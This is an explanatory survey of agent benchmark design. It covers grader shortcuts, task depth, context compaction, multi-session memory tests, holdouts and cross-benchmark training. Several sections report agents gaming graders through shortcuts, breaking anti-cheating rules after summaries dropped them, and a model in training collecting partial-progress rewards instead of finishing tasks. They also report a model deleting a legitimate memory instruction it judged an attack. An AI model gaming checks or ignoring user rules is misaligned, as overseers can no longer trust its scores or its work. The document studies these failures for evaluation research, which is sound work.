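The test is not fully independent of the models it ranks, although Postman did not enter an agent. One company's models wrote the tasks, checked that they were solvable and repaired the ones that failed. Other models from the same family appear in the ranking. The top model on the 20-subtask chains came from a different family, but this does not rule out an advantage for the family that wrote the tasks.

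### Six ways around the grader

Automatic grading makes dependency tasks cheap to run, but a mistake in the grader can remove the dependency without anyone noticing. APIFlow-Bench's makers had already checked that each subtask's grader rejected an agent that did nothing, accepted the reference solution and rejected corrupted evidence. A reviewer then tried to break the finished graders and found six faults:

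| What was wrong | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could copy the required value from other data without fetching it | Accepted a shortcut | Use a value available only from the correct request |
| A summary page gave the total, so the agent did not need to read every page | Accepted a shortcut | Remove the total and require a marker from the last page |
| The agent could guess the address of the final value and skip the chain | Accepted a shortcut | Require the earlier steps and an identifier the agent cannot guess |
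| The agent could read a value before the step that was supposed to produce it | Accepted a shortcut | Block access until that step is complete |
| The grader expected one success code, but the service correctly returned another | Rejected correct work | Accept both codes |
| The grader required a currency that the agent had no way to know | Rejected correct work | Compare only the number |

The four shortcuts would have made the tasks easier than they appeared and weakened any conclusion about long chains. All the reported results date from after the repairs. One reviewer made a single pass, so more faults may remain.

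### Why multiplying success rates can mislead

If the steps of a 20-step task were independent, an agent that completes each step 95% of the time would complete the whole task 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. Wan and colleagues did the same calculation with the measured success rate for each subtask and predicted that agents would pass 41.4% of the chains of 20. The agents passed 74.4%.

One reason is that the chains don't require every subtask. The agent receives a single instruction for the final goal, and the grader checks the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The median successful run made only 14 calls, so it almost certainly didn't carry out all 20 subtasks separately. A "chain of 20" in this benchmark therefore has far fewer than 20 dependent steps.

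The other reason is that an agent that succeeds on one step is often more likely to succeed on the next. Suppose an agent understands a service perfectly in half its runs and never fails a step, but fails 10% of steps in the other half. Its average success rate per step is 95%, but it completes 20 steps in ½ × (1 + 0.9²⁰) = 56% of its runs, rather than the 0.95²⁰ = 36% expected if steps were independent.

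The prediction can also be too high. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recommend using the product of the per-step success rates as a baseline. In their example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when starting from a correct program, so the product is 0.8⁴ = 41%. A success rate of 41% on the whole job would need no special explanation, since four repairs offer more chances to fail than one. A rate of 10% would suggest that something about the long session makes the work harder, such as earlier mistakes or a cluttered history.

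They summarise the difference as

Γ = ln(predicted success rate / observed success rate)

This is 1.41 for the agent that succeeds 10% of the time. For the chains of 20 in APIFlow-Bench, it is ln(41.4 / 74.4) = −0.59, which is negative because agents did better than predicted. Neither value is enough to determine the cause.

Peng and colleagues review ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked bug repairs, which provides evidence that an agent's earlier work can harm its later work. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct program, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. To claim that a memory system prevents this damage, researchers would need to compare the same agent under both conditions, not just report a low score on long tasks.

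### Measuring whether a long task has real dependencies

A task can take many turns even if no step depends on an earlier one. For example, an agent might rename 100 files one at a time when a single command would do. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the result of one before it can choose the next.

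A task's estimated depth is the smallest turn limit under which either of two models passes. The agent is told its limit, which is 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, and is stopped when its turns run out.

A control experiment used tasks in which each step needed the answer to the previous one. In one version, all the steps were in a readable file from the start, and both models wrote a script that solved the whole chain within three turns. In another, the answer to each step was the key for decrypting the next, so the agent couldn't plan ahead. No model completed even six of these steps in three turns.

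The team applied the method to 734 tasks from six existing collections that test or train agents on a computer's command line. Of the synthetic tasks that the main model could solve, 94% needed at most three turns. In two of the four synthetic collections, nearly nine in ten needed only one turn, so the agent could write every command before seeing any output. One of these two collections, TMax, had a reported average of 16.3 turns per task.

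Human-written tasks were not much deeper. In a sample from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89% of the solved tasks needed at most three turns. The main CWL test therefore used tasks that were independent of one another and mostly had few internal dependencies.

Depth also predicted difficulty better than the number of turns did. On the human-written tasks, other models had lower pass rates on deeper tasks, even after the team adjusted for the amount of work (a correlation of −0.31). Once depth was known, the number of turns an agent normally took did not help predict difficulty.

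A deep task does not necessarily require memory. If each step needs only the latest output, an agent can go through 40 turns in sequence and safely forget everything older. Waiting also adds to depth, because the harness waits at most 60 seconds for each command, so a slow command can use up several turns. To test whether a task requires memory, researchers also have to remove an earlier result and see whether the later step fails.

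Huang and colleagues did something similar with 105 tasks of their own, most of which have six parts. When they ran the reference solutions with a whole part skipped, the next part failed in 462 of 501 cases (92.2%). When they removed only the key step of a part, the next part failed in 421 of 500 cases (84.2%). In the remaining cases, either the next part did not need the missing piece or its grader did not detect that the piece was missing.

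Delivering a task in parts forces an agent to take at least one turn per part, so the team also merged the parts of 25 tasks into single instructions. They report that depth did not fall for 17 of these tasks. However, nine of those were counted only because the model failed the merged task within the original limit, possibly because the longer instruction was harder. Only the other eight clearly kept their original depth. The remaining eight of the 25 became shallower, mostly by one level.

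The tasks designed alongside the depth measure have a median depth of 40 turns, against one or two for all the others. Because the same people designed both the measure and these tasks, this result alone would not be convincing. Other people's tasks provide stronger evidence. Terminal-Bench 2.0's task writers had rated the difficulty of their tasks before this measure existed, and the tasks they rated as hard were usually deeper.

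## Realistic agent tasks and recorded user sessions

The designer of a synthetic dependency task decides how often an agent will need its memory. Researchers have less control over this when they use tasks that weren't invented for the benchmark, such as rebuilding a real program, or when they study recordings of people using agents. They still choose which tasks to include, what the agent can look up again and what counts as success, so a realistic test can also favour one kind of system.

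### Compaction on three long benchmarks

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* compares five context compaction methods on long tasks from existing benchmarks. The team was not promoting a new method. They ran all five in the same open-source harness, OpenCode, so differences between harnesses could not affect the results.

In the default method, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Of the four variations on this method, one also deletes old tool results, one also saves the full history to a file, one deletes the model's earlier reasoning before it writes the summary, and one has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

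The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, which three of the study's five authors helped create, it trains a small language model. The team used three of PaperBench's 20 papers, two ProgramBench programs and six PostTrainBench tasks. They ran each task twice in each setting, so each setting has only about six runs on PaperBench and four on ProgramBench.

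The team first varied how much history an agent could build up before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest limit and twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were similarly flat. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was the exception. On PaperBench it scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more, where it matched the other two models. Newer models may write better summaries, or models with larger windows may have had more practice at continuing from a summary, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

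At the 160,000-token limit, none of the alternatives clearly beat the default method, and some hurt particular models. Deleting earlier reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Haiku's summaries. Neither change clearly hurt Opus, so a team that tested them only with Opus could honestly report that it found no clear harm.

With so few runs, a flat line could easily hide a drop of a few points. The scores also cover only runs that ended in a valid submission, because the team relaunched failed runs until enough had succeeded, so a method that caused more failures would not look worse in the main results. The team reports failure rates separately, and no method failed consistently more often than the others.

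### Rules that exist only in the history

The first message of each ProgramBench task contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. After compaction, the agent still has these rules only if the summary includes them.

The summary instructions explicitly required constraints that should persist, but the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. A language model judged the summaries, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of a researcher who labelled 110 of them without seeing its answers. Some of the rise over a run may come from the mix of models, since GPT-5.3-Codex compacted more often than Opus at the lowest limit and also omitted more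 rules.

The ordinary scores do not show this loss. The agent can recover forgotten progress from its files, but not the rules, because no file contains them. The score is the share of tests the rebuilt program passes, so forgetting the ban on using the internet does not lower it and might raise it.

The team therefore rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. Under ordinary scoring, runs stayed within 0.07 of their task's average regardless of how many compactions they included. Under the stricter scoring, runs with no compactions were 0.03 below average, and runs with 32 or more were 0.28 below.

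This is weak evidence that compaction leads agents to cheat, because longer runs also offer more opportunities to cheat and there were few violations. Ten of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule on the two main programs did so before the first compaction. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the latest summary had omitted it and in 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore much stronger evidence that summaries omit rules than that these omissions change what agents do.

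### Instructions from real users

Benchmark tasks usually state the goal once, but people who work with an agent keep adding instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a dataset of real coding sessions, with the conversation, the agent's tool calls and a record of who wrote which code. The users in these sessions were often very particular about what they wanted and how the agent should do it.

The compaction study used 44 of these sessions in which the agent's history had been compacted at least once. A language model extracted 269 user instructions that still applied at that point, then judged whether the next summary kept each one.

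| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Do not touch a particular file | 36.8% |
| All instructions | | 19% |

The summaries lost the second and third kinds about six times as often as the first. A judge from another company found a higher overall loss rate, 24.5%, but the same pattern. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sample contained only 39 instructions about how to work.

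The pattern fits the explanation about files, since an agent can often tell from its code what the user asked it to build, but not that the user wanted to review each phase. The effect on users is less clear. When a lost instruction became relevant again, agents violated it in 7 of 24 cases (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for instructions that the summary had kept, but this difference could also be due to chance.

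Ordinary compaction would look almost harmless on a benchmark of feature requests but poor on a benchmark of instructions about how to work. The CTXAgent team chose its own mix of planted facts and rules, but recorded sessions offer an outside basis for choosing the mix. In this sample of sessions, 36% of instructions described features and 14% described how to work. The sample covers only one harness, Claude Code, so these shares may differ elsewhere.

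### Interrupting tasks that an agent can solve

CompAct-Bench measures the effect of compaction by interrupting an agent partway through a task. Chen and colleagues started with tasks that an agent had solved in all three screening runs, and recorded one successful run of each. They stopped the run at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had the model under test shorten the history to about a tenth of its size. The original agent then continued from the shortened history, with the files as they were at the interruption. It could take only as many further actions as the recorded run had needed to finish.

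The benchmark has 79 web-search tasks from BrowseComp, 96 programming tasks from SWE-bench and 25 office tasks from an internal collection. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the 12 models that wrote the summaries, and 68.5% with the best model, Claude Opus 5.

Chen and colleagues also tested the agent without any history. The table gives its success rates. The rows for summaries are averages over all 12 models.

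| Task | What the agent had after the interruption | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Original files, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Programming | Files with its changes, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Programming | Files with its changes, and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Web search | No history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
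| Web search | A summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

Late in a programming task, the changed files alone raised the success rate by 56 points, and the summary added another 14. Early in the task, the summary added nothing. In web search, where the agent has no files, the summary added 26 to 27 points at every stage.

The choice of tasks affects how much a better summary appears to help. Claude Opus 5 led the lowest-ranked model by 30 points on web search but by only 13.5 on programming. Both kinds of task are realistic, so a team that sells a compaction method could defend a benchmark made up entirely of either.

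CompAct-Bench shows much larger losses than the study of long benchmarks, partly because its conditions are harsher. Its programming runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far too short for a normal harness to compact. The agent also ran out of allowed actions in more than 90% of the failures. The screening runs had no such limit, so it may explain part of the fall from 100% to 56.7%. An agent that kept its full history under the same limit would be a fairer baseline. The limit affects comparisons between the 12 models less, because all of them faced it.

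The test also cannot detect the loss of rules seen in ProgramBench, because the agent always receives the original task instructions again, word for word.

Several of the benchmark's authors work at Tencent, whose model HY3 came sixth of the 12. Claude Opus 4.8 continued the search and programming tasks, and another Claude model wrote the most useful summaries. A Claude agent might work better with Claude's summaries, but the office tasks give little support for this. An OpenAI model continued those tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the least useful summaries for it. There were only 25 office tasks, so this is weak evidence either way.

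### Tasks that span several sessions

An agent may also need information from an earlier session. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones.

In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that have to suit one another. In the travel tasks, it starts with one person's itinerary and adds five to eight companions, who might ask for dinner with an earlier traveller or a better-rated hotel than someone else's. In the web-search tasks, it receives, one at a time, the conditions that identify a person or thing. For the mathematics and physics tasks, specialists spent eight to ten hours per task splitting a research paper's argument into questions. People wrote or checked the tasks, but much of the material came from existing benchmarks.

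The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with different kinds of memory. The memory systems Letta, Mem0 and Mirix process information before storing it. "Search by meaning" stores the original text and retrieves relevant passages. The last column gives the percentage recalculated with every task counted equally.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average of the five | Average over all tasks |
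|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 | 5 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 | 7 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| Mirix | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 35 | 13 | 5 |
| Search by meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

He and colleagues contrast these low scores with "near-saturated performance" on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, although vendors dispute some of the LoCoMo scores. The contrast is a good reason not to assume that an agent that recalls conversations well can also use its memory to do a job.

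This result is weaker evidence that the memory systems failed, because the agent did badly even with the full history, which contains everything a memory system could retrieve. The team also gave the agent the correct results of earlier sessions and short notes on how to proceed. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics and from 6% to 11% in web search, but stayed at 5% or below in shopping and travel. Most of the remaining failures must have other causes, such as poor reasoning.

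Whether the memory systems help depends on how the results are averaged. The full history beats Letta and Mem0 when each of the five subjects counts equally, but both systems beat the full history when each task counts equally, because there are 221 web-search tasks and only 20 in physics. Under equal weighting of subjects, a single physics task moves the average by one percentage point.

An example in the paper shows that splitting a realistic question across sessions can make it artificial. The original question gives a long list of clues about a scientist, but the first session asks only for someone who earned their first degree at a different university from their later ones. The agent answered Barack Obama, kept that answer in later sessions, and then named Obama as the scientist with 95% confidence. A memory system that preserved this early guess perfectly would have made the problem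 worse.

Two of the benchmark's authors helped create memory systems that it tests. Yu Wang worked on Mirix, and Siru Ouyang worked on ReasoningBank, which averaged 12%. Neither system did well, so the benchmark does not obviously favour them. He et al. repeated part of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and again found no general advantage for the memory systems.

### Checking a synthetic workload against real traces

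Researchers can use both synthetic and recorded material, and check one against the other. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of serving speed, which measures how quickly hardware and software return a model's output, not whether an agent succeeds at its task.

The team recorded how many turns agents took on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and how many tokens went in and out on each turn. A generator then produced artificial sessions with the same statistics. To validate the generator, the team replayed real and artificial programming sessions on the same model, GPU and serving software, and compared how long each request took.

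| Artificial sessions | Error over all requests | Error on turns 10 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Text resembling code, with a different opening in each session | 21.6% | 31.1% |
| The same, with reuse of earlier calculations switched off | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Text resembling code, with the same 1,024-token opening in every session | 2.4% | 3.2% |

Matching the token counts was not enough because servers reuse cached calculations when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Real agent sessions often share an opening, such as the harness's standard instructions. The first artificial sessions did not, so the server repeated work it could skip for the real ones. Adding a shared opening removed most of the error.

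Lau and colleagues validated the generator with one model, one type of processor and sessions from SWE-bench. They also chose the final version by its performance on this comparison, so the 3.2% error may be slightly too low. Testing the unchanged generator on a different model and different recordings would be a stronger check.

Researchers could run a similar check on tests of agent memory by comparing two memory systems on both synthetic tasks and real work, to see whether the gap between the systems is about the same. Matching the number of turns and the length of the history would not guarantee a similar gap, because a long session may contain few steps that really depend on earlier ones.

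### Realistic material from one developer

Companies that run agents for customers have realistic material that outsiders lack, but it reflects their own products. Letta, which makes the memory system tested in MemoryArena, published results in 2026 from a private benchmark called Context-Bench V2. Its staff looked for common failures in records of agents in production and generated synthetic tasks that target those failures. Each test agent starts with memories based on those of one of Letta's internal agents, such as an office manager or a coding assistant. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the conversation.

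Some design choices add realism. Real agents' memories become cluttered over time, so Letta runs each scenario with both the original memory and a tidied copy. An outsider who invented an agent's memory might not think to include duplicated or outdated notes.

Other choices reflect Letta's own product. The agents keep files in Letta's storage system and load skills the way its harness expects. The benchmark also rewards particular ways of managing memory. In one scenario, a new complaint arrives when the memory already contains three dated corrections about office orders. Claude Fable 5 replaced the corrections with a general rule, which Letta counts as success, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth. A general rule is probably better for an office manager, but a company that needs an exact record of customers' complaints might prefer the dated entries.

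In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 found an unexplained standing instruction in its memory, judged it to be an attack and deleted it. Letta counts this as a failure because the instruction was legitimate. A security company could build the same scenario with a malicious instruction and count the deletion as a success.

Context-Bench V2 compares language models, so its results are not a direct claim that Letta's harness is better than others. Letta (2025) similarly described an earlier benchmark of its own as a comparison of models with the framework held constant. The risk is therefore that the ranking of models is biased. A model that works well with Letta's files may rank lower in a harness that stores memories differently. Running the same scenarios in a second harness would test this, but outsiders cannot do so because the benchmark is private.

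Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) presents an open-source alternative that is not tied to one memory system. According to Microsoft, customer-support agents fail mainly because they skip policy checks or misuse tools, not because they forget facts. Both companies base their tests on business use, but they test different things because they see different failures.

### Replayed sessions and live use

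The users in a recorded session cannot react to a new system. If a user's fifth message is "yes, use the second option", a new agent that offered no options, or listed them in a different order, receives an instruction that doesn't match what it said. Replaying whole sessions therefore favours agents that behave like the recorded one.

Even if a new agent departs from the recording in an important way on only 3% of turns, only about 40% of 30-turn sessions (0.97³⁰) would still make sense at the end.

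Replaying recorded sessions also misrepresents how users correct an agent. Users in a recording repeat an instruction when the original agent forgets it. A new system that forgets a different instruction gets no reminder, so it may look worse than it would in practice. A system that forgets nothing still receives all the old reminders and gets no credit for making them unnecessary.

These problems matter less when a study doesn't need the user to react. The SWE-chat analysis checked which instructions the recorded summaries kept and whether the recorded agents then followed them, without testing a new agent. CompAct-Bench repeats recorded commands up to the interruption and then lets the agent continue freely, which works because its tasks involve no further user messages. Replay also suits AgentPerfBench, since a server's speed doesn't depend on whether the conversation makes sense.

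A simulated user can respond to what a new agent does, but its responses reflect the habits of the model that generates them. For example, a simulator that repeats every instruction the agent forgets would make that agent look better than it is. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark that puts coding agents in conversations with dynamic users, cites earlier work that calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users". *SWE-chat* proposes testing such simulators against its real sessions.

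Live use avoids both problems. A company could randomly assign its users to the old or the new memory system and compare how much work they finish, how often they repeat themselves and what they pay. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so a large enough difference would be good evidence that the new system caused it. But such a trial is slow, and two systems never receive exactly the same session. The result also applies most directly to the people who took part, so a trial among Letta's customers would measure how well a memory system suits people who had already chosen Letta.

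## Agents tuned or trained against a benchmark, then tested on new tasks

An agent can overfit to a benchmark even if its developers never see the answers. Suppose an agent keeps running out of time while it installs old software packages. Its developers raise the time limit, then add an instruction to try earlier versions, then a rule for a common error message. Each change is sensible and may help users too. But the developers chose what to fix from the agent's failures on this benchmark, so after fifty such changes the agent is best at handling the kinds of problems the benchmark contains. New tasks can reveal this if they present different kinds of problems.

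### Matching the holdout to the claim

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate holdouts and some had none. They distinguish four levels of agent generality and argue that each needs a different kind of holdout. The examples below are for an agent that reruns the code of scientific papers.

| Claim about the agent | What the holdout should contain | Example |
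|---|---|---|
| It works on one particular collection of problems | New problems from the same source | More medical papers from the same archive |
| It can do one task wherever the task arises | The same task with material from other sources | Physics papers |
| It can do many tasks in one domain | Tasks not used in development | Extending a paper's analysis to new data |
| It is a general-purpose agent | Domains not used in development | Arranging a business trip |

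Developers can test on a perfectly clean holdout and still overstate the result by claiming more generality than that holdout supports.

An agent may also depend on something that the benchmark provides but users may not. Kapoor and colleagues tested three elaborate coding agents on a version of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, that includes example tests for every problem. All three agents run their code on these tests and try to fix any failures. A much simpler strategy, which asks the model again with slightly more randomness after each failure, was about as accurate as the best of them. One of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much as the simple strategy. The simple strategy would lose most of its value on tasks without tests, and the elaborate agents might too.

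### CORE-Bench after repairs

CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the published code of scientific papers and answer questions about the results. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a readme file, but no other instructions for running the code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) returned to the benchmark after agents began to score close to 100%.

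CORE-Bench v1.1 is a corrected version of a 45-task benchmark. Its developers read the records of strong agents on the original tasks and found 15 errors, including wrong answers in the key, malformed questions, grading mistakes and unsolvable tasks. In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a saved file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. The developers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones built in the same way. The new version has 39 tasks, 29 of them from the original set. They also changed the grader to accept answers it had wrongly rejected, such as unrounded numbers.

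These repairs make it harder to tell whether developers fitted their agents to the old benchmark. Correcting a wrong answer in the key raises an agent's score, while closing a shortcut lowers it, and neither change depends on how the developers built the agent.

Separating the causes would require testing the same agent, unchanged, on several sets of tasks. The difference between its scores on the original and repaired tasks would show the effect of the repairs. A lower score on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty than on the repaired ones would suggest that the agent had been fitted to the particular tasks. A further drop on papers from other fields would suggest that it had been fitted to the original fields.

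Nadgir and colleagues report a single score for each agent configuration on v1.1, which combines the repaired and new tasks. But six of the 20 configurations solved at least 38 of the 39 tasks, so each of them solved at least nine of the ten new ones and did not rely on familiarity with the old tasks.

The team also built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), which has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The original benchmark covered computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Twelve configurations of OpenAI's harness, Codex, were tested on both benchmarks. The table shows the eight that used Codex's default settings.

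| Model in Codex (reasoning effort) | CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Bench OOD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 84.6% | 89.5% | +4.9 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 87.2% | 94.7% | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 94.9% | 100% | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium) | 97.4% | 89.5% | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 92.3% | 84.2% | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 94.9% | 89.5% | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 97.4% | 89.5% | −7.9 |
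| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 97.4% | 100% | +2.6 |

Across all 12 configurations, the average fell from 94.0% to 90.8%, a drop of less than one task out of 19, and the new tasks may be a little harder. But the test is too small to rule out a substantial drop for any one agent. An agent that solves 17 of 19 tasks scores 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 97%.

The way the team chose the 19 tasks may also have raised the scores. After a first round of repairs left 24 tasks, the team examined the ones that the Codex agents had failed and removed five because of errors. An agent that failed all five and solved 17 of the other 19 would have scored 71% before the removal and 89% after. Removing faulty tasks is right, but checking only failed tasks will miss those that agents passed for bad reasons.

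A bigger limitation is that the study does not test agents that developers had tuned to CORE-Bench. Codex is a general coding product, and nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI tuned it on the benchmark. The study gives no OOD score for CORE-Agent, a harness that shares the benchmark's name, or for the researcher Nicholas Carlini's custom version of Claude Code, which was the first sign that agents were reaching the benchmark's ceiling. The results therefore support the claim that a general agent can rerun code in other fields.

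A harness can evidently suit one model far better than another. CORE-Agent had both the highest and the lowest score on v1.1, solving every task with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 51.3% with GPT-5.4, which solved 94.9% in Codex. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 tried to read answers from images of figures in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading from images usually worked if the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time if the agent had given up on the code.

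The study also includes a small randomised trial on 20 machine-learning and social science papers. Five people tried to reproduce a result from each of ten papers, with help from Codex and GPT-5.4 in half of the attempts. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long, and the agent needed no human help in 19 of its 25 sessions. This is more direct evidence that the agent is useful outside the benchmark. However, the five participants had co-written the study and knew when they had the agent's help, and the trial had no verified results to check their answers against.

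### Training on office work and testing on other benchmarks

Training can fit a model to a benchmark more closely than hand-tuning, because it adjusts the model itself to whatever the grader rewards. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in an early version of its training, which rewarded partial progress at several points in each task. The model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

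A team at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built 403 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsing, and held out 40 of them. The team first trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 3,000 successful attempts at the other 363 tasks by a different model, Kimi K2.6. It then trained Qwen on the same 363 tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

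The team tested the model on the 40 held-out tasks and five external benchmarks before and after training. The training used no tasks or graders from the external benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain (points) | Increase relative to starting score | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own holdout | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | 175% | 19% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 43% | 12% |
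| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 28% | 7% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 | 10% | 12% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 6% | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 | 6% | 5% |

The average external gain is 5.4 points, less than a third of the gain on the team's own holdout. The 12-point gap is not a reliable measure of co-design bias, because a point on a benchmark where the model starts at 10% may represent more or less progress than a point on one where it starts at 55%. The last two columns show that SWE-Bench Pro improved almost three times as much as τ²-bench relative to its starting score, but training removed a larger share of the failures on τ²-bench. The holdout gain is the largest by every measure, so the training probably did help most on similar tasks, though how much more it helped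 depends on the measure.

The holdout is also small, with 40 tasks. The model went from solving 4 of them to solving 11, and the standard error of that gain is probably between 6 and 9 points. The 8-point gap between the holdout and Toolathlon could therefore be due to chance. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is two or three tasks.

Testing on more tasks would reduce this noise, but it would not show how much the result depends on the particular training run. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of randomness, so a second run with the same tasks and settings could produce a noticeably better or worse model. Mehta and colleagues did only one full run, so they do not claim that the gains are statistically significant.

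The external benchmarks differ in how independent they are of the training. Toolathlon, which had the largest external gain, inspired the training tasks, and some of its tool software appears in them. The team also considered Toolathlon scores when it chose which models to use. SWE-Bench Pro is a stricter test because the training included no software engineering. The model's score improved there too, and because the benchmark has 731 tasks, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were included. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test of its code also rose, from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the training never explicitly rewarded testing.

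Some of this improvement may have come from imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than from the office tasks themselves. The experiment did not measure the effects of the two training stages separately. Training a model on Kimi's attempts at unrelated tasks would be a useful control. The training also gave poorly scoring attempts some credit for effort, such as making several tool calls. On Toolathlon's office tasks, where the model initially solved nothing, part of the gain may have come from ending fewer attempts early.

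A second training pass through the same tasks did not improve the model, and a third made it worse, which the team attributes to overfitting.

### Deep Research and BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained its web-research agent, Deep Research, on data meant to make the agent good at BrowseComp tasks. Deep Research answered about half of the questions, while GPT-4o with web browsing answered about 2%.

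Deep Research's score is good evidence that it could find obscure facts through long searches, which is a useful skill. The score is weaker evidence about other web research, such as comparing suppliers or weighing conflicting medical studies, where there may be no short answer to check. Because the test and the training data shared a purpose, research questions of a different kind, written by other people, would better test how far the skill extends. The shared purpose does not mean that Deep Research had seen the answers.

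### REUSE: accepting improvements without revealing scores

Some agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools or code over many rounds and keep the changes that score best on a fixed benchmark. Luck and gradual adaptation to the benchmark's tasks can both inflate the scores. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose REUSE, a method for using the same tasks across all the rounds while limiting the risk of accepting a false improvement.

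In each round, the agent uses separate development data to propose one or more new versions of itself. REUSE runs each new version and the current one on the hidden benchmark, and compares them only on the tasks that one passes and the other fails. If the two were equally good, each should pass about half of these tasks. REUSE accepts a new version only if it passes so many of them that luck is a very unlikely explanation. It then tells the agent only which version it accepted, if any, and not the scores or which tasks the agent failed.

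This secrecy makes the guarantee possible. If each round tests one version, ten rounds can produce only 1,024 different sequences of acceptances and rejections. The hidden tasks can influence later proposals only through that sequence, which limits the number of comparisons the search could reach. REUSE requires enough evidence to cover all of them. Detailed scores would give the search far more information to adapt to.

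Let α be the acceptable chance of making any false acceptance during the whole search, t the current round, p the number of versions accepted so far, and K the number of versions per round. The permitted chance of error for a single comparison is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways that p acceptances could be spread over the earlier rounds. By default, half of δ goes to the decision and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted version is truly better than the one it replaced.

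The amount of evidence required grows quickly. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, the old and new versions get different results on 40 of them, and α is 5%.

| Test | Wins needed out of 40 | Smallest lead that passes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test of a single version | 26 | 6 |
| REUSE, first round, one version | 29 | 9 |
| REUSE, first round, eight versions | 31 | 11 |
| REUSE, fourth round after three acceptances, one version per round | 33 | 13 |
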